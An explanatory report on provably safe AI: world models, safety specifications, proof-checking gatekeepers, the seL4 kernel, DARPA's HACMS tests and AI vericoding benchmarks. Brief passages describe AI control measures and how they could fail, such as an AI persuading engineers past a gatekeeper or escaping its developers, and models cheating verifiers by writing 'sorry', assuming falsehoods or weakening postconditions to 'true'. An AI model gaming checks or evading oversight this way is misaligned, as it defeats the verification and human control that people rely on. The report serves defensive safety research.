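# Verified components or end-to-end guarantees: a division among advocates of provably safe AI

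## What a safety proof covers

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers use a mathematical proof, not just test results, to support the claim that a system is safe. Its methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that software or hardware meets a written requirement in every case that a mathematical description of the system allows. According to Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), engineers were routinely using automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software by 2000. Research applying these methods to the dangers of advanced AI is a newer and much smaller field. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, a short overview, estimates the field's workforce at between 10 and 100 full-time equivalents.

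Advocates of provably safe AI agree that testing is not enough, but they disagree about what needs proving. Some seek guarantees for single components or well-understood domains, such as an encryption library, a valve controller or a program that an AI has written. Others hold that the main danger comes from general AI, meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, and that only a proven limit on everything such a system can do to the world would address that danger.

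Testing gives evidence about the conditions of the test. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles as long as conditions stay the same, but that may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Language models are harder to test, because evaluators try a finite list of prompts and users will type others. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British public research programme, Dalrymple (2024) asked for a bound on unsafe behaviour that testing cannot establish, because it must hold for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions.

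### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, written in a logical language, of what a system must do or must never do. Some are easy to write, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Others are hard to write, such as a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether advice does harm depends on diverse facts about the world, and that people disagree about edge cases of harm. Even rules that look simple have exceptions. A self-driving car should stay on its side of a double yellow line, but Ben Goldhaber, a co-author of the 2024 paper, observed in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?* that it should cross the line to avoid a person in the road.

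A proof is a finite chain of steps in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. It can cover infinitely many cases because programs and data have a regular structure. Dougherty (2025), in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, describes the usual technique, induction, which works because a few basic constructions generate every case. Take a program that sets a counter to zero and afterwards only adds one to it. The counter starts at zero, and adding one to a non-negative number never gives a negative one, so the counter is never negative, however long the program runs. This argument holds for the whole numbers of mathematics. But on a machine that stores the counter in 32 bits, adding one to 2,147,483,647 can wrap round to a negative number, so a proof about the program as it runs on that machine has to include a description of the machine's arithmetic.

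Finding a proof can be extremely hard, since the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with their length, but checking one takes little computation. A proof checker is a small program that confirms that each step of a finished proof obeys the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the proof language Metamath that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time. This matters for AI safety because people can let an AI of unknown intentions search for a proof without having to trust the AI. They still have to trust the checker, the axioms and the statement that the proof establishes. Dalrymple calls what the AI hands over a proof certificate, which contains enough information for a very simple algorithm to confirm the answer.

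People still need to examine the statement being proved, because a flawless proof of the wrong statement is worth little and no proof checker can detect the mistake. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 second version of the programme thesis, that as proving scales up, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

### World model, specification and verifier

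A proof about a program can cover only the program's outputs. Most harm happens beyond those outputs, to people, equipment and finances, so a proof about harm needs a mathematical account of how outputs lead to outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues call this account the world model. It is the first of three parts in the architecture they named "guaranteed safe AI". The second, the safety specification, defines which effects are acceptable in terms of the world model. The third, the verifier, provides an auditable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model.

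The appendix to their paper puts this in symbols. Let *S* be the possible states of the world, *A* the actions the AI can take, and *O* the observations it can receive. A policy π is a rule that turns past observations and actions into the next action.

- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- A specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The number might be the probability of an accident.
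- A verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, and may return a range that contains it.

The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's answer for (π, *m*) lies in a permitted set, such as all accident probabilities below one in ten thousand.

The world model returns a set of distributions rather than a single one. This lets a modeller who doesn't know the odds of an event include every possibility that the evidence leaves open, and require the proof to hold for all of them. Odds that are known can be written down directly. If the resulting model contains every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly some that it cannot, it is a sound over-approximation. A safety proof that holds in such a model also holds in reality, even if the model is crude.

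The definition also sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee, which may be a strict proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. The world model should cover every potential future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification, which is easy for a system with few effects, such as a thermostat. The paper grades the specification, verifier and world model by rigour.

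The world model in this architecture is separate from any internal model of the world that a neural network may have formed in training. Ammann, also a co-author of the 2024 paper, said in the podcast that developers want humans to be able to audit the external model, whereas nobody can yet read the internal one reliably. If the verifier can show that a proposed output is acceptable, the AI itself may remain a black box.

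### The gatekeeper

In this architecture, the AI can propose an action or a program, which a trusted checker lets take effect only if it comes with a valid proof of its safety. Dalrymple called such a safeguard a gatekeeper. His 2024 workflow used it to check a whole autonomous system and its certificate before deployment, but a gatekeeper can also check each output separately.

Older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI restricted its channels, for instance by letting it only answer questions. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Ammann objected that an AI that talks to people can persuade them to act for it. A gatekeeper restricts what may pass through the channel, but whether that is an improvement depends on the specification. If the checker examines a program only for memory errors, it will not catch a dangerous sentence addressed to the engineer who installs the program.

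Computability theory sets a further limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a guardrail as a machine that decides whether a given program may run on a given input. It proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block every dangerous program and no others, for any non-trivial danger defined by what programs do. A finite blacklist also fails, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs. The title is broader than the theorem, which rules out only a perfect judge of all programs. A gatekeeper can still refuse any program that arrives without a proof, accepting that this excludes some safe ones. As Dougherty remarks of ordinary code, a program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture (an unsolved problem about prime numbers) is false is a bad program, and a reviewer would reject it anyway. How much useful work a gatekeeper turns away is a practical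 question, and the answer varies with the domain.

### Three scopes of guarantee, and a water tank

Safety guarantees differ in scope. The narrowest is that a program's output meets its specification for every permitted input. A wider one is that a controller keeps a system in the safe region from every permitted starting state and under every disturbance included in the model of the system's surroundings. The widest is that the probability of a general AI causing harm stays below a fixed limit, whatever task it receives and whatever channel it acts through. This report calls the first two bounded guarantees, meaning proofs about one component or one well-understood domain under stated assumptions. It calls the third an end-to-end guarantee.

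A small example shows what each involves. A tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at no more than 5 litres a minute. A sensor reports the level with an error of at most 2 litres, and a controller signals the inlet valve to shut when the reading reaches 90 litres. The valve is fully shut within one minute of that reading and then stays shut.

The program's specification is that the controller outputs the command to shut for every reading of 90 or more. If the sensor delivers a two-byte number, there are 65,536 possible readings, and an engineer could try them all. If the controller also uses the previous 59 readings to detect a stuck sensor, there are about 10 to the power 289 possible inputs, and only a proof can cover them. The proof establishes that the program meets this specification, but it includes no description of the water.

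For the controller, the specification is now that the level never passes 100 litres. The proof assumes the facts about the inflow, sensor and valve, and that the tank starts below 90 litres. Because the sensor errs by at most 2 litres, the reading must have reached 90 by the time the true level is 92. Water can then flow for at most one more minute, adding at most 5 litres. The level therefore cannot pass 90 + 2 + 5 = 97 litres.

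The proof doesn't require a forecast of the inflow, because it holds for any pattern between 0 and 5 litres a minute, including sudden surges. If the water company replaces a pump upstream and the inflow can now reach 10 litres a minute, the bound becomes 90 + 2 + 10 = 102 litres, and the guarantee no longer holds. The code is still correct, and so is the proof that it orders the valve shut at every reading of 90 or more. With these figures the tank is safe up to an inflow of 8 litres a minute, but that limit can't be found by inspecting the software.

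An engineer who feared a change of pump could have assumed an inflow of 10 litres a minute from the start and set the valve to shut at a reading of 85, which restores the bound of 97. This assumption is a sound over-approximation. If the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a minute, the tank loses 5 litres of usable capacity.

If a general AI ran the town's whole water supply, part of its job would be the tank problem on a larger scale, with many tanks and pumps, pressure limits and a range of possible demand. Ammann lists water and wastewater operations among the example domains for verified control, along with medical devices and industrial processes. If the AI can only set pumps and valves, the guarantee is still about a controller. The model of the water system is large, but most of it comes from hydraulics.

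A general AI might also order treatment chemicals, hire contractors, schedule repairs, write to residents and alter the control software. Each of these is an action in the set *A*, so the world model must return its possible consequences. To do that, the model must cover water chemistry and enough human physiology to determine which dose harms whom. It must also cover the electricity supply, the suppliers, the staff, and every outside computer that the AI can reach. Events elsewhere matter too, because domains interact. Dalrymple gives the example of an epidemic lockdown, which changes the pattern of demand on a power grid. It would also change the demand for water. The specification would still require that the tank not overflow, but this would be one of a great many requirements.

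People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they remark that such a model would amount to a general AI. They suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. If an engineer at the waterworks might respond to a message in any physically possible way, then some response opens the wrong valve, and the gatekeeper can approve no message. If the modeller trims the set to reasonable responses, it may leave out what an engineer does after weeks of skilful persuasion. Caution meant losing 5 litres in the tank example, but here it could mean losing most of what the town wanted a general AI for. Ammann accepted a limit of this kind in the podcast, where she said that the framework is not suited to producing a verifiably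 safe natural-language chatbot. Goldhaber qualified this with "not yet".

The harm limit also needs a definition. Dalrymple wrote one in 2024 as an example of a specification for an AI controller. It requires the probability that somebody comes to harm under the AI's control who would not have come to harm had the AI done nothing to stay below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand. The comparison excludes harms the AI had no part in, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. At the waterworks, if the AI has replaced the human operators, "doing nothing" may mean that the pumps stand idle and the town has no water. Most residents then suffer harm in the baseline, so a careless controller adds few new victims and could pass. The specification would have to compare the AI with a competent human operator or include the duty to supply water, and somebody would have to define either of those in the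 same formal language.

### The gap between the model and the world

All three guarantees have premises about the world, even the one for the program, which presupposes that the chip executes instructions as its manual describes. It is possible to state what this does to the strength of a guarantee. Call the proved bound *p*: as long as reality behaves in a way that the model allows, the probability of harm is at most *p*. Call the probability that reality falls outside the model δ. Harm can come about while the model holds, which has a probability of at most *p*, or while it does not, which has a probability of at most δ. Therefore

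probability of harm ≤ *p* + δ.

The second term, δ, is the model gap, and no proof inside the model can reduce it. For the tank, *p* is zero because an overflow is impossible within the model, so all the remaining risk is in δ: the new pump, a jammed valve, a sensor damaged by ice. Suppose that in some larger system the proved bound is one in ten thousand and the chance of a model failure is one in a hundred. The total is 1.01 per cent. Improving the bound a hundredfold lowers the total only to 1.0001 per cent. Past a certain point, more proof barely reduces the risk, and the money is better spent on measuring inflows.

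The gap widens over time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the simplest case in a footnote. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that satisfies the specification inside the model will satisfy it in reality, over *n* steps, with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a minute, this lower bound falls to about 0.59 after a year (525,600 steps), so even a perfect proof would leave up to a 41 per cent chance of a violation. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limited periods of deployment, after which the system must pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

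They also want monitors that compare incoming observations with the model's predictions and hand control to a backup controller when the two diverge. For the tank, a flow meter on the inlet would be enough. The backup has to suit the domain. They note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car, and the same is true of a town's water supply.

Practitioners of formal methods know the model gap under several names. Dougherty distinguishes failures in which the computer did not do what the specification required from failures in which it did, but the specification was wrong about the world. Proof closes only the gap between specification and implementation. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* separates four levels, with a substantial difficulty in each gap between them: the properties people want, the specification meant to ensure them, the implementation, and the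 reality beneath it. The gap between wanted properties and specification also affects the formula above, where "harm" means harm as the specification defines it. If the specification covers only overflow from a town's tank, lead in the water does not count as harm.

The size of δ has to be estimated from evidence, and the three scopes differ sharply in how much evidence there is. Chip makers know the error rates of their products, and a water company has years of records on inflow. There is no comparable record for a general AI in open-ended use, and the system itself may change what is being estimated. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that powerful AI will create situations without precedent. Unlike a pump, a capable optimiser looking for better ways to do its job might find, by design or by accident, the one condition that the engineer forgot.

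The same paper argues that this is no reason to give up on world models. Every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least states them explicitly, so others can challenge them. That is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't provide an estimate of δ.

### Narrow guarantees and general AI

A general AI can provide a narrow guarantee. Suppose the town asks one to write the controller for the tank, and it returns a program with a proof that the level stays below 97 litres. If a checker accepts the proof, the guarantee is as strong as if a cautious engineer had written the program, even if the AI is deceitful, because the check does not depend on the author. Ammann's 2026 thesis relies on this arrangement, with fleets of AI agents producing software and other artefacts together with their proofs, so that people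 do not need to trust the agents blindly. In the podcast, Goldhaber described the same idea as a variation on the researcher Eric Drexler's proposal to find safety in narrow systems, with a general AI supplying the narrow solutions.

The town's proof covers only the program, not what the AI writes in its covering letter, the next program it delivers, or what it does with its access to the company's network. Conversely, a small neural network that only operates one valve is a narrow AI, but it comes with no guarantee if its makers have only tested it. Shallow Review similarly separates the aim of getting highly trusted outputs from AIs that are not fully trusted from the aim of placing a gatekeeper between people and a potentially dangerous system. Achieving the first aim would make a general AI more useful, but it would leave open whether the AI is safe to have around, unless verified outputs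 were the only thing that could ever leave the machine.

### Two positions

The incremental position is that bounded guarantees are worth pursuing now, for their own sake or as steps towards something larger. Dougherty states this position clearly in a 2025 essay. He wants verified infrastructure, such as the SSH protocol that administrators use to log in to distant computers, because it is a public good in any case and because it might slow down an AI that had escaped its developers' control. He regards proofs about neural networks themselves as a non-starter and says he is not trying to prove an AI "correct". In his account, verified software is one of several layers of defence, all of them imperfect.

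The most demanding position is that only an end-to-end guarantee for general AI addresses the main danger. Its best-known source is Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, whose subtitle calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They envision general AI as code that carries its own proof of compliance, on hardware that runs only such code. On this view, anyone who wants to be sure that an AI never escapes or invents a bioweapon must make these formal requirements and never run a version without proof that it meets them.

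Most people's views fall between these two positions. Tegmark and Omohundro also list nearer targets, such as secure logins and privacy protocols, and call them valuable steps. In a comment about self-driving cars on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro granted that effective techniques already exist for software, operating systems and chips, and that the AI and social levels are more challenging. The 2024 paper, which both men signed, describes quick partial successes as plausible and useful even if its most ambitious proposals fail. Goldhaber hopes to start with infrastructure and software and expand to other areas as modelling gets easier. Dougherty favours a gatekeeper, a protocol in which an AI can affect the world only through code that it has proved correct. He reports one firm disagreement with Omohundro, who told him by email that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification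 and the world than fully embrace defence in depth.

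## Verified software and AI-written code

The argument for applying proof to software first has four premises:

- Insecure software is a near and large route to AI-enabled harm.
- A proof excludes whole classes of bug, while testing only samples a program's behaviour.
- AI is making proofs cheap.
- Checking a proof requires no trust in whoever wrote it.

If these conditions hold, an AI can write software that people can rely on without reading it, and attackers equipped with AI will find fewer flaws to exploit. Somebody must also write down correctly what the software should do. This condition is unstated in the argument and is probably the hardest to meet.

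### Software flaws as a route to harm

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) uses cars to show how much damage a software flaw can do. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage plugged into a car's diagnostic port and found that they could replace the software on every computer in the car, including those that control the brakes and the accelerator. A year later they did the same without touching the car. One of their four methods was a song that played normally on a PC but made the car's CD player write data past the end of the memory reserved for it (a buffer overflow) and run the attackers' code. In 2015 two other researchers disabled a Jeep's transmission while a reporter was driving it on a highway, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

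Few people have the skills to turn a flaw into a working attack. Fisher and colleagues describe how "exploit kits" sold in criminal markets made those skills less necessary. One kit from 2010 combined ten known vulnerabilities, so buyers could break into computers without finding any themselves. An AI that can write exploits also reduces the need for those skills, and its user doesn't have to wait for someone else to assemble a kit.

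AI also increases the amount of flawed code. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that AI produces code faster than people can review it, and that its mistakes are hard to spot because the code looks right and often passes a few tests. Some of this code is already used in safety-critical and security-sensitive systems.

There is a good case, then, that this route will soon be practical. It is harder to judge how large a danger it addresses compared with other dangers from AI, because bugs in code are only one reason computers are insecure. Fisher and colleagues also list weak passwords, poor configuration, untrustworthy users and flawed hardware, and they limit their own work to implementation errors. A proof about a login program does not stop an employee from giving a password to a persuasive caller. People in the field also disagree about whether securing software counts as AI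 safety.

### What the seL4 team proved

The microkernel seL4 is the main evidence for the power of proof. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a bug there can cause arbitrary damage. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible and leaves the rest, including most device drivers, to ordinary programs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, or 48 lines for every line of the kernel.

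The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification defines what each operation does. An executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code implements them. The team proved that the C code can do only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification allows only what the abstract specification allows. On some types of processor, an automatic tool extends the proof to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

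Further proofs show that the specification provides security. According to the seL4 project, a program running on the kernel cannot change data without authorisation (integrity), learn other programs' information without authorisation (confidentiality) or interfere with their access to resources (availability). Not every version of the kernel has all of these proofs.

If C code does only what its specification allows, it contains no buffer overflows, because an overflow makes a program do something the specification doesn't permit. The same reasoning excludes null-pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic exceptions. Verification rules these errors out without anyone having to find the inputs that trigger them, as a tester must. At Amazon's scale, a one-in-a-million event happens every second. Fisher and colleagues cite engineers at Amazon Web Services who turned to formal methods because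 their systems had too many reachable states to test.

The record since then supports the claim. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its verified code since the team completed that proof in 2009, although it has found defects in the unverified parts. This is the project's own count, but the contrast is informative because both kinds of code come from the same project and see the same use. Outside evidence comes from John Regehr's team, which tested various C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a comparable proof. In six years of processor time, the team found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where every other compiler had some, and the few it found elsewhere in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover.

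Fisher and colleagues report that designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the tools took nine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including documentation, for an early version with 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covered 7,500. The verified kernel is not much slower than rival kernels. It passes a standard message between programs in 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified microkernel.

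seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the team takes for granted, including the following:

- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in a proper starting state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
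- For confidentiality, the model contains every channel through which information can leak. The team knows this to be false, since the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

A reviewer can examine such a list much faster than 10,000 lines of kernel code. But the confidentiality proof doesn't rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long the kernel takes to respond.

### Confining unverified code

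The main practical use of a verified kernel is to contain programs that nobody has verified. On seL4, a program can use a service or a piece of memory only if it holds a capability, a token of authority that the kernel stores separately from the program's data. Five of the kernel's six system calls require a capability, and the sixth lets another program use the processor.

Suppose a drone's computer runs a flight program and a camera program. The engineer gives the camera program capabilities for the camera and for its own memory, but none for the flight program's memory. If the camera program tries to write there, the kernel blocks the write, whether the cause is a bug or an intruder. The integrity proof holds for any program in the camera program's place, so nobody has to inspect the camera program. The engineer still has to distribute the capabilities correctly. For some versions of seL4,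 the team has verified a program that distributes them at start-up according to a written description.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this design against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. According to DARPA, the tests began on a small quadcopter and moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter. A team of professional attackers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, cut off its operator and fly it themselves. In the team's final report, the Air Force Research Laboratory (2017) describes the attackers' role as keeping the developers focused on realistic attacks.

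In the first phase, the developers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including flight control and communication with the ground, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the system was free of memory errors, that it discarded every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. These proofs do not cover how well the quadcopter flies. The attackers again had six weeks and the full source code, but this time they did not get in.

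For the second phase, the developers added a separate mission computer running seL4 and divided it into two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other held Linux and an unverified vision program, since few real systems consist entirely of verified parts. The attackers received root access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there with administrator privileges. In six weeks they failed to break out of the partition, disrupt the vehicle's operation, or break in remotely. In one test they attacked from inside the Linux partition while the quadcopter was flying. The attack destroyed the vision program, but every function needed for flight kept working. Boeing set up its helicopter similarly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling.

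The third phase added verified geofencing, which overrides other commands to keep a vehicle inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a rogue maintenance worker nor malware already installed on a camera module could make the helicopter leave its set area.

The attackers' failure is itself a test result, from one team with six weeks per attempt. The rules excluded physical attacks, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. The account by Fisher and colleagues also comes partly from DARPA staff. Even so, the exercise provides evidence, which the proofs cannot, that the proofs' assumptions held on a real vehicle while skilled people looked for exceptions.

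HACMS also reduces how much software has to be verified. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software to the level of seL4, and they recommend proving only the parts that the security of the rest depends on. An operator could use the same design for AI-written code of unknown quality by running it in the unverified partition. However, confinement blocks only what the capabilities forbid. If the flight program takes directions from the vision program, a compromised vision program can send false directions through a channel that the kernel is supposed to leave open.

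### How an AI writes a program and its proof

In an undated paper, Trustworthy Systems put the cost of formally verified high-assurance systems at roughly 200 to 400 dollars per line of code. People with the skills were also scarce: Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification, is an attempt to remove both obstacles. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested it with the following procedure:

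1. A task begins with a specification. It gives the types of the inputs and outputs, the preconditions (what the program may assume about its inputs) and the postconditions (what must be true of its result).
2. The AI receives the specification in a file with gaps for the code and the proof, and fills them in.
3. A script searches the answer for known ways of cheating.
4. The verification tool checks whether the proof shows that the code meets the specification.
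5. If either check fails, the AI receives the error messages and tries again. It may change the program as well as the proof, for instance to make the program easier to prove correct.

One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result contains only zeros and ones and that its value equals the sum of the two inputs. The specification doesn't describe how to carry digits, so the AI has to work out an algorithm and prove that it gives the right sum for lists of any length.

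The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in the language Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verification tool for the language Rust), and 7,141 in Lean (a programming language and proof assistant). In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does most of the logical work, and the AI supplies hints, such as statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the AI has to choose the proof steps itself. Bursuc and colleagues drew on existing collections of programming and verification problems and on the documentation of mathematical libraries. They removed existing code and proofs, and used language models to translate many specifications between the three languages. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

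Nine commercially or openly available models had five attempts at each task, or ten at each problem in a set about arithmetic with very large numbers. A task counted as solved if at least one model solved it. The headline success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
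| Rust (Verus) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Combining the models' results is a reasonable way to measure what a user could obtain, because the verification tool identifies the successful answer without the user's judgement. However, the combined results allow up to 45 attempts on most tasks and up to 90 on the large-number problems. The Lean figures exclude 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8 per cent.

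Proving an existing program correct is easier. DafnyBench tests this skill on 782 programs with specifications, and Claude 3 Opus set the first record, 68 per cent, in June 2024. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise to 96 per cent in just over a year, but the higher figure combines the results of several models. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89 per cent, which is still a rapid improvement. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark cited the 96 per cent and the three headline rates and predicted that they would soon be much better. He hopes eventually to deploy verified code in place of the neural networks that wrote it.

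Most of the tasks have solutions under 100 lines long. Success became rarer as solutions grew longer, so the success rates cannot be extrapolated to a program the size of seL4.

### Results from 2026

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still describes the vericoding benchmark as the largest of its kind for code. Newer benchmarks set different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 2025 rates. *VeriContest* (2026) uses 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust with Verus and tests each stage separately. The strongest of ten models wrote correct code from a plain-language description in 97.51 per cent of cases, an adequate specification in 57.16 per cent and a proof in 13.82 per cent. It completed the whole sequence in 6.76 per cent. This low figure doesn't show that models got worse, because *VeriContest* required the model to write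 the specification, which Bursuc and colleagues had supplied.

A more elaborate procedure helps somewhat. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) divided the work among seven AI agents, with separate agents for planning, specifying, coding and proving. On the *VeriContest* problems taken from the website LeetCode, their system succeeded end to end in 7.79 per cent of attempts, compared with 5.51 per cent for the best previously published result. They caution that the two systems had different budgets and opportunities for repair.

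*AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models equivalent specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, which separates the difficulty of a problem from that of the language. Dafny was again the most practical, with Verus and Lean well behind. Models change quickly, so these percentages may soon be out of date. The order of difficulty has been more stable, with code easier for AI to write than proofs.

There is less evidence about larger projects, but some of it is encouraging. In slides from June 2026, Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker of the programming language Move, the component that checks how programs use references to data. The work took 27 working days, about a quarter of the estimated five to six months without AI, though no second team did the work without AI for comparison. Theorem, a company with an interest in the conclusion,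 makes a stronger claim in *lf-lean*, that AI's ability to produce verified software is catching up with its ability to produce ordinary software.

On this evidence, proving that a small function meets a given specification now often takes little work with AI, especially in Dafny. AI has also reduced the work of producing proofs for whole systems, but nobody has yet measured well by how much.

### The project to verify Signal

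Signal Shot, an attempt to verify the messaging service Signal, should provide a better measure. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation (a non-profit led by Tegmark) and Lean FRO announced the project in April 2026. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, says it aims to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation, which protect the messages of more than 100 million people. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) describes a wider target, including the Signal app. It calls the project a challenge to the community and says Cryspen intends to contribute its own tools.

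Signal Shot's organisers chose Lean even though AI models do worse on benchmarks in it than in Dafny or Verus. Lean FRO's *Signal Shot Pre-Launch* (2026) gives as reasons that Lean is open source and that every AI system that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs had used it. The organisers are betting that progress in mathematical proof will carry over to software.

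Some of the groundwork started in Verus. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Formally Verifying* tracks 607 functions in a Verus project on curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show a parallel effort on the same library in Lean, with a map of each function's dependencies and verification progress. In June 2026, Lean FRO still called Signal Shot a "moonshot" and listed the tools it would combine. The organisers had not announced a finished proof.

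### Checking proofs from an untrusted author

The fourth premise follows from how proof checkers work, provided that the checker is small and the author cannot change what it checks. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) used two commercial AI provers on cryptographic code from real products. Every proof had to pass Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each inference. The seL4 team relies on a similar design in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and advises anyone worried about its proof to worry about the assumptions first.

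The weak points are around the checker. Bursuc and colleagues had to block several tricks that would have let a model pass without proving the theorem. A model could insert a command that makes the tool assume a falsehood, from which anything follows. In Lean it could write "sorry", the standard placeholder for a missing proof. It could also replace the postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies. Their script rejected such answers and kept the models from altering the specification. They found no other cheating when they inspected a small sample of the successes by hand, five for each combination of language and source.

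The size of the trusted program also varies between tools. Dafny and Verus depend on automatic solvers, which are much more complicated than a kernel that only checks finished steps. The seL4 team uses one such solver, Z3, in its proof about machine code and concedes that the solver doesn't provide as much assurance as Isabelle/HOL. Users of the language in which AI has the highest success rate therefore have to trust more software.

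Klaus and colleagues also depend on tools that translate Rust into Lean, because Lean checks the translation, not the original program. If the translation is wrong, a valid proof may describe a different program from the one people run. All these cases still require trust in the people who built the surrounding tools, though not in the AI.

### When the specification is too weak

A program can be useless even if a valid proof shows that it meets its specification. For example, a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. An AI returns a function that always outputs an empty list, along with a proof that the function meets the specification. The proof is valid because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

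The programmer can repair the specification by adding that the output must contain exactly the input's items, with the same number of copies of each. If it required only that the same values appear in both lists, a function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and pass. With copies counted, the only acceptable output is [1, 3, 3], so the function has to sort the list.

Even this specification may omit something the programmer cares about. If the list contains hospital patients ranked by urgency, the hospital may want those with equal urgency to stay in order of arrival, but the specification permits any order among them. It also sets no limit on how long the function may take.

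Experts make such mistakes too. Lahiri discusses a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", although the empty list satisfies it. The correct version requires an item to be in the result if *and only if* it appears in both lists.

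Automated tools caught that error. Lahiri describes a method that tests a specification before anyone writes the program, using sample inputs and their correct outputs. In his terms, a specification is sound if it accepts every correct output and complete if it rejects wrong outputs, which the tools create by altering the correct ones. For the sorting function, the input [3, 1, 2] has the correct output [1, 2, 3], which can be altered to [ ], [1, 2], [1, 2, 2] or [3, 2, 1]. The requirement that the output be in order rejects only the last, for a score of one in four, whereas the repaired specification rejects all four.

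This measures agreement with the examples, which somebody has to choose. Lahiri's main point is that only the user can decide whether a specification is right, because the intention it should capture exists only in the user's head. For example, when asked to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and another expects [1, 3, 4], which leaves out any number that occurred twice. Both readings have precise specifications, and a proof assistant will accept a correct program for either, so checking can't establish which one the user meant.

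An AI can, however, ask users what they intend. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri co-developed, looks for inputs that make its candidate programs give different results, then asks the user to approve or reject a sample result. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but it suggests that users can settle many ambiguities without writing logic themselves.

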